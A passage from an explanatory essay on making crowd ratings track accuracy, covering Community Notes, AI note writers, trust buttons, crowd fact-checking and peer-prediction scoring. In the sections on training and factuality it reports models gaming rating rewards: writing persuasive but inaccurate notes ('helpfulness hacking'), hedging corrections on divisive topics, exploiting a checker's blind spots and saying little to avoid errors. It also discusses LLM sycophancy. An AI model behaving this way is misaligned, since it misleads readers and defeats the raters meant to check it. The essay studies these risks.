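Crowds may also judge some subjects better than others. *Two Fault Lines* cites research in which a small, politically balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. It also cites work in which crowds' credibility ratings agreed more closely with those of journalists than with those of scientists. Shared mistakes could therefore be a bigger problem for notes on science, where few raters have the background to notice them.

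The opposite failure is easier to observe. The paper *Community Notes* (2025) points out that bridging can neglect claims that people can verify but still disagree about politically. DiResta gives the example of rumors that officials had rigged the count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers and the Associated Press disputed the rumors, and both people and AI systems wrote notes, but no note got enough support from both sides to appear. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no displayed note on 93.1% of the posts it identified as spreading false claims about the midterms.

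These missing notes reveal little about the accuracy of the notes that do appear, but they do mean that an operator can't treat a low helpfulness score as evidence that a note is false. A model trained on the scores may learn to avoid accurate corrections on divisive subjects, or to word them so cautiously that they no longer correct much.

### Training on community feedback

Li, De and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, anticipated some of these problems in a 2025 proposal. They suggested training AI writers with what they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a note, and the system would use those predictions to calculate an expected intercept, which would serve as the reward. This reward is harder to game with partisan appeals than one based on total approval.

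They also warned that models trained this way could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, a risk they call "helpfulness hacking". A capable model might assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, which would make its errors harder for raters to spot. They also worried that notes would converge on one bland style.

Li and colleagues want to leave the rating to people mainly because of trust. They argue that people accept Community Notes because a varied group of volunteers decides what appears, and that AI judges could turn it into another form of top-down fact-checking. This is a strong argument about legitimacy, and human raters are also a useful check because they don't have exactly the same blind spots as the AI writer. But it doesn't resolve the concern about accuracy, because the raters are the people a persuasive false note would fool. They suggest giving raters AI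 tools that look for flaws in a note, which could help as long as raters still make the final decision.

The Community Writer now puts part of this proposal into practice, using ratings to shape its training, filters and quota. Miller and colleagues describe its speed, output and approval in detail but report no audit of its accuracy. They cite the vaccine study as evidence that Community Notes is accurate, but people wrote the notes in that study in 2022 and 2023, before any AI writer had learned from the ratings.

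## Ways to collect ratings that track accuracy better

Hiding scores can stop early votes from determining which posts win, but it won't help readers tell which posts are true. An operator who wants better ratings therefore needs to know what is wrong with the current ones.

### Hiding scores and controlling what people see

The simplest protection against herding is to hide a post's score until the reader has voted. Glenski and colleagues did this in their image game, which revealed the Reddit scores for three seconds after each choice. Hiding scores takes little effort, but readers lose a quick guide to what deserves their time. A site could reduce this problem by hiding scores only while a post is new, when each vote has the most influence on later ones.

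Unequal exposure is harder to remove, because a list sorted by hidden scores still puts popular posts at the top. Random order removes it, and downloads in the music market were less unequal when songs appeared in a random grid instead of a ranked list. But on a forum where bots write thousands of posts a day, a random page would be mostly dull. One compromise is to fill a tenth of the slots at random and use only the votes from those slots to choose or train models. If people voted equally often in every slot, a board with 5,000 votes a day would get 500 usable ones.

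An operator can also keep the ranked page and correct for position afterwards. Suppose 600 people look at the top post and 80 look at the tenth. The top post gets 60 upvotes and the tenth gets 12. Dividing upvotes by the number of people who looked gives approval rates of 10% and 15%, which reverses the posts' order. To estimate how many people look at each position, the operator can swap some posts at random and see how their votes change. The corrected figures can be very noisy, though. The 15% comes from only 80 people and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the tenth post's lead could easily be due to chance.

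None of this controls who decides to vote. Glenski and colleagues point out that people with strong feelings about a post are more likely to rate it, and that campaigners can recruit voters. Both problems shrink if the site assigns people posts to rate, as the game did with its pairs of images. But few people visit a forum to do assigned work, so an operator who can't make the work fun would probably have to pay them.

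Visible popularity may influence people less when they are asked to judge accuracy. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines, each shown with a randomly chosen level of likes, shares and comments. The engagement numbers had no detectable effect on the ratings. The numbers may have seemed less meaningful in a survey than on a familiar site, so this result isn't a good reason to leave scores visible. But asking people to rate accuracy might reduce herding as well as making ratings track accuracy better.

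### Trust and distrust buttons

An operator can't tell from an upvote whether a reader liked a post or believed it. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig and colleagues (2023) tested buttons that separate the two. They showed 106 people 100 posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them false, and let each person click any combination of "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust".

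People clicked "trust" on 9.9 percentage points more of the true posts than of the false ones, and "distrust" on 15.6 points more of the false posts than of the true ones. The corresponding gaps were only 6.0 points for "like" and 3.4 for "dislike". Suppose an operator scores each post by its trust clicks minus its distrust clicks. By a rough calculation from these averages, about 75 readers per post would be enough to separate a typical true post from a typical false one by two standard errors. With likes and dislikes, it would take about 380. (Many posts aren't typical, and extra readers can't fix that.)

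People also used the new buttons more. They clicked "trust" on 28% of posts and "distrust" on 34%, compared with 19% for "like" and 24% for "dislike". This suggests that asking a more serious question may not put people off.

The researchers then tested whether the feedback changes what people share. In an experiment with 288 people, those who saw how many others trusted or distrusted their posts shared 18 percentage points more of the true posts than of the false ones. The gap was about 8.5 points for people who saw likes or dislikes, and about the same for those who saw no feedback. The effect on what people believed was small. When they rated each post's accuracy from 0 to 100, their average error was 47 points with trust or distrust feedback and 51 with likes or dislikes, compared with 50 for someone who answered 50 every time.

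These platforms were simulated, and everyone who reacted to posts had all four buttons, which made the difference between liking and trusting obvious. If a forum only renamed its upvote button "trust", regular users might keep clicking it for jokes they enjoyed. Offering both kinds of button is probably safer. It also lets the operator see which posts people like but don't believe.

### Crowds as judges of accuracy

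Asking about accuracy is useful only if people can judge it. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged as worth checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. The researchers averaged the ratings of politically balanced groups.

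The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. Ratings from eight ordinary people who could also see the publisher's name correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and ratings from 22 people at 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that small crowds can match professionals, but this comparison favors the crowd. An average of three fact-checkers contains less random error than one fact-checker's rating, so other ratings correlate with it more strongly. If each pair of fact-checkers correlates at 0.62, another professional should correlate with the average of three at about 0.72. The crowd still came impressively close, given that its members spent about 36 seconds on each article.

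When a random true article was compared with a random article that wasn't true, the true one got the higher rating from 26 raters 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed and between 74% and 78% for the others. Ten raters cost about $0.90 per article. Since the researchers assigned the articles, anyone trying to manipulate the result would have needed many accomplices among the hired raters.

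Crowds judging fresh stories did worse in *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021). Every day for 39 days, the researchers picked the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality sites. About 90 Americans and a panel of fact-checkers then judged each article within 72 hours of publication. In *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), the researchers reported that the most common answer in random and politically balanced crowds was accurate less than 63% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common answer among the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, close to the 69.4% benchmark for the articles in that test.

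The choice of articles could explain much of the difference. Allen and colleagues used a mix of mainstream and low-quality sources, and many of their articles were months or years old. People may also judge a headline differently from a full article. The most worrying possibility for an operator is that crowds do worst on new claims from unreliable sources, because a bot that invents things produces claims of that kind.

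People may find it easier to judge sources than individual articles. Allen and colleagues cite earlier work in which crowds' ratings of news publishers closely matched fact-checkers' ratings, though people tended to distrust publishers they didn't know. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) also cites a 2019 study by Pennycook and Rand, in which Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on which news sites were mainstream and which were hyperpartisan or fake. A bot forum could similarly have people rate each bot instead of each post. This would combine many judgments, but it would put new bots at a disadvantage and wouldn't catch a reliable bot's occasional mistake.

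How the operator combines the ratings also matters. *In Crowd Veritas*, a 2025 study of statements about COVID-19, found that the average rating agreed with PolitiFact's experts better than the median did, and that a majority vote did worst. A graded scale therefore seems better than a yes-or-no vote, since it records how sure people are.

### Asking raters to check sources

Readers can't spot some errors without looking something up. Resnick and colleagues tested whether making people look for evidence improves their ratings. They used 368 articles from the two studies of crowds just described. For each article, three groups of 54 people rated how misleading it was. One group only opened the article, another had to search for evidence and submit a link, and the third reviewed links that the searchers had found. Each group had equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives.

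The researchers compared each crowd's average rating, and those of panels of other journalists, with the same journalist's rating, which avoids the earlier study's unfair benchmark. Without research, it took about eight people to match one journalist, and even 54 didn't match two. When people searched for themselves, between three and four matched one journalist and about 15 matched three. Reviewing other people's links worked almost as well for small groups but less well for large ones, perhaps because everyone who saw a misleading link made the same mistake.

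Searching also reduced political disagreement. The correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings rose from 0.82 without research to 0.88 with searching and 0.90 with shared links. The researchers paid $0.50 per rating without research and $1 with it, so matching one journalist would have cost about $4 per article either way. Searching was cheaper for meeting higher standards. About $15 of searchers' ratings matched three journalists, while $27 of ratings without research didn't match two. Some of the improvement may have come from the searchers being more careful to begin with, since only 28% of the people assigned to the search task passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned to the simpler task.

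Searching online can also mislead people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people who searched for information about false or misleading news were more likely to believe it. In one experiment, people judged an article, searched online and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true", while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to "false or misleading". The effect was about as large for articles several months old, so a lack of early fact-checks doesn't explain it. It appeared mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality sites, which often repeat each other's stories.

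Both findings could be right. Resnick and colleagues measured how closely a crowd's ratings across all the articles followed a journalist's. Searching could improve that match even if it made people trust some false articles more, as long as it raised their trust in true articles more. Aslett and colleagues did find that searching increased belief in true stories from low-quality sites. A search probably works better against a claim that a model made up, which no other site repeats, than against a rumor the model picked up from the web. Operators could require a reputable source, but someone would have to decide which sources qualify.

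### Expert audits of a random sample

An operator can audit a forum to measure how closely its votes track accuracy. If experts check 200 random posts and find that 80% are accurate, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. The same audit can estimate the correlation between scores and accuracy to within about 0.14, which is enough to distinguish a correlation of +0.2 from one of −0.1. With only 50 posts, the margin for the correlation would be about 0.28, and the operator might not be able to tell whether votes favor accurate or inaccurate posts.

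The sample has to include posts with low scores. Otherwise the operator learns how accurate the high-scoring posts are, but not whether they are more accurate than the low-scoring ones. The audit of vaccine notes on Community Notes had this limitation.

A random sample will usually miss rare hoaxes, so the operator should also check every post that is about to be shown widely or go into training data.

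Experts are slow, and they don't always agree. The fact-checkers hired by Allen and colleagues could spend up to 30 minutes on each article in a trial round. At that pace, three people would need a total of 300 hours to check 200 posts, though most forum posts are shorter than news articles and might take much less time. Using more than one expert is worthwhile because all three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles.

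### Showing raters AI evidence or AI verdicts

AI can do some of the research for raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters.

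The AI also estimated its own confidence. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of human raters. Having people judge those sentences and the AI judge the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. An operator could save human effort in the same way if the AI's confidence reliably predicts its mistakes.

The researchers then randomly assigned raters to different kinds of AI help on the hard sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy wasn't significantly better than with no help. These raters were about 86% accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments, as in a debate, neither helped nor hurt accuracy, and raters may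 have ignored them.

Hoq and colleagues also found signs that AI verdicts influence people. Ratings rose or fell with ChatGPT's label for a headline, which ranged from "accurate" to "inaccurate". But ChatGPT chose the labels, so the headlines it labeled accurate may have been more believable even without them. The Google DeepMind experiment is better evidence because it compared people with and without the AI's help on the same sentences.

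If raters follow a model's verdict, their ratings are no longer an independent check on that model. A mistake that the AI writer and the AI checker share could then look as if people had confirmed it. Showing raters only the evidence reduces this risk, although the AI still chooses that evidence.

Even this kind of help may not stay useful for long. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%, apparently because of practice. Evidence no longer helped on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate. The study's best result was 91.3% accuracy, when the AI shared the work with raters who saw its evidence. Practice may explain part of that result too, because some of those raters had taken part before, and practiced, unassisted raters later reached 90.3% when they shared the work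 with the AI.

AI criticism might help writers more than voters. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) had 893 people write fact-checking notes and revise them after feedback from GPT-4. Among people who used the feedback, counterarguments were the most likely to improve a note, but people were less willing to engage with them. Other participants rated the notes for helpfulness, so the result doesn't show that the notes became more accurate.

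### Paying for honest ratings

Raters may be careless, or say what they think others want to hear. Paying them for correct answers would help, but the operator usually doesn't know the correct answer. The operator could instead pay them for agreeing with each other, but this can pay the best raters less. Suppose a nurse notices a dangerous dose in a post and expects 90% of the other raters to miss it. If each match with a random rater pays $1, the nurse can expect to earn $0.90 on average by calling the post accurate and $0.10 by rating it honestly.

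Peer prediction pays raters according to how well their answers forecast what another rater will say. Suppose people who find an error expect 30% of other raters to find it too, while people who see nothing wrong expect 10%. If a rater answers "inaccurate", the operator forecasts a 30% chance that another rater will say the same, and pays more if that forecast is better. Someone who found an error thinks 30% is the right forecast, so they would expect to earn less by lying, which would change the forecast to 10%.

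The operator has to know those percentages in advance. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) also points out that honesty is only one of many stable outcomes, and that raters may earn at least as much if they all give uninformative answers, such as calling every post accurate.

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec (2004) introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removes the need to know the percentages. Each rater gives an answer and also forecasts how everyone else will answer. The score is

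$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share giving the rater's answer}}{\text{average forecast for that answer}} + \sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of raters who gave answer $k$, and $y_k$ is the rater's forecast of that share. The "average" in the first term is a geometric mean. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second penalizes inaccurate forecasts.

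Suppose that 70 of 100 raters call a post accurate and 30 call it inaccurate, with the same forecasts as before.

| | Raters who say "accurate" | Raters who say "inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 70% | 30% |
| Their forecast for "inaccurate" | 10% | 30% |
| Everyone's average forecast for their answer | 83.5% | 13.9% |
| Points for the answer | −0.18 | +0.77 |
| Points for the forecast | −0.15 | 0 |
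| Total | −0.33 | +0.77 |

The minority scores higher because its answer was about twice as common as people had predicted. This scoring rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. They therefore expect their answer to be more common than the average forecast, which includes forecasts from people who disagree. The proof that honesty is a stable outcome assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and reason correctly from their own opinions.

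Some evidence suggests that the method works on people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes surveys that asked people whether they recognized brands and scientific terms, a third of which didn't exist. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize the fake items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. Glenski and colleagues cite a study of product ratings in which the method gave the same results as ordinary ratings, but faster and with much less variation.

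However, raters can answer honestly and still be wrong. Suppose 15% of raters sincerely believe a hoax, and everyone else expects only 5% to believe it. Belief in the hoax is then more common than most raters predicted, so the believers score well. The method also takes raters more effort than a click, and its scores are hard to explain to the people they affect. It makes more sense for a paid panel than for a public forum.

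*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the same scoring without human raters. A model answered each true-or-false question many times and forecast its own answers, and the Bayesian Truth Serum score served as the reward in reinforcement learning. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

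Mytsyk and colleagues suggest the improvement comes from rewarding rarer answers more. But in one of their tests, rewarding only the forecasts also reduced sycophancy, which this explanation doesn't easily account for. Their method rewards a model for sticking to what it already believes, so it can't supply facts the model lacks. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) also applies peer prediction to language models. Its method rewards an answer for making other participants' answers easier to predict, and the paper proves that nobody gains on average by being the only one to lie.

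### Keeping a separate measure of factuality in training

A single vote combines a reader's opinions about truth, style and tone, and the operator can't separate them afterwards. If a new model gets 5% more upvotes, it may be more accurate, or it may be funnier and slightly less accurate. To find out which, the operator could measure factuality separately, using paid raters who check each sentence, as in the Google DeepMind study, or an AI checker that experts audit regularly.

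How training combines factuality scores with approval scores also matters. Suppose a charming false answer gets 0.9 for approval and 0.5 for factuality, while a plain true one gets 0.5 and 0.8. If the operator averages the scores, the false answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If the operator first rejects every answer with a factuality score below 0.75 and then compares approval, the true answer wins. Meta's project with Love reactions added its rewards together, so a higher predicted chance of a Love reaction could make up for a lower helpfulness score.

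A minimum standard works only as well as the checker that enforces it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sentences are false, and a checker is right about 87.7% of the true sentences and the same share of the false ones. It lets through about 25 false sentences and blocks about 98 true ones, so the share of false sentences falls from 20% to about 3%. That is a large improvement for one round of filtering, but in repeated training the model may learn to write the kinds of falsehoods the checker misses.

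A model can also avoid errors by saying very little, so the operator needs to measure whether answers are complete. The operator should also keep some expert audits out of training so that they remain an independent test. No study seems to have trained the same model on crowd votes with and without a separate factuality requirement, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

| Fault | Remedy | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
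|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Hide scores until people vote | Random early votes changed final scores on a news site | Popular posts still get more views |
| Exposure | Random slots, assigned posts or position correction | Random order made music downloads less unequal | Fewer or noisier votes |
| Votes reward appeal | Ask about trust or accuracy | Globig and colleagues: trust buttons separated true from false posts better than likes | Crowds did worse on fresh stories from unreliable sites |
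| Raters can't see errors | Require a source | Resnick and colleagues: about 15 people who searched matched three journalists | Searching can increase belief in false stories |
| Nobody knows how well votes track accuracy | Expert audit of a random sample | No direct test, but the margin of error is easy to calculate | Slow, and likely to miss rare hoaxes |
| Raters lack time to research | AI evidence without a verdict | Jain and colleagues: accuracy on hard sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3% | No benefit once raters had practice |
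| Careless or dishonest answers | Bayesian Truth Serum | Surveys with fake items | Rewards sincere mistakes |
| Training trades truth for approval | Separate minimum standard for factuality | No direct test | Models may exploit the checker's mistakes |
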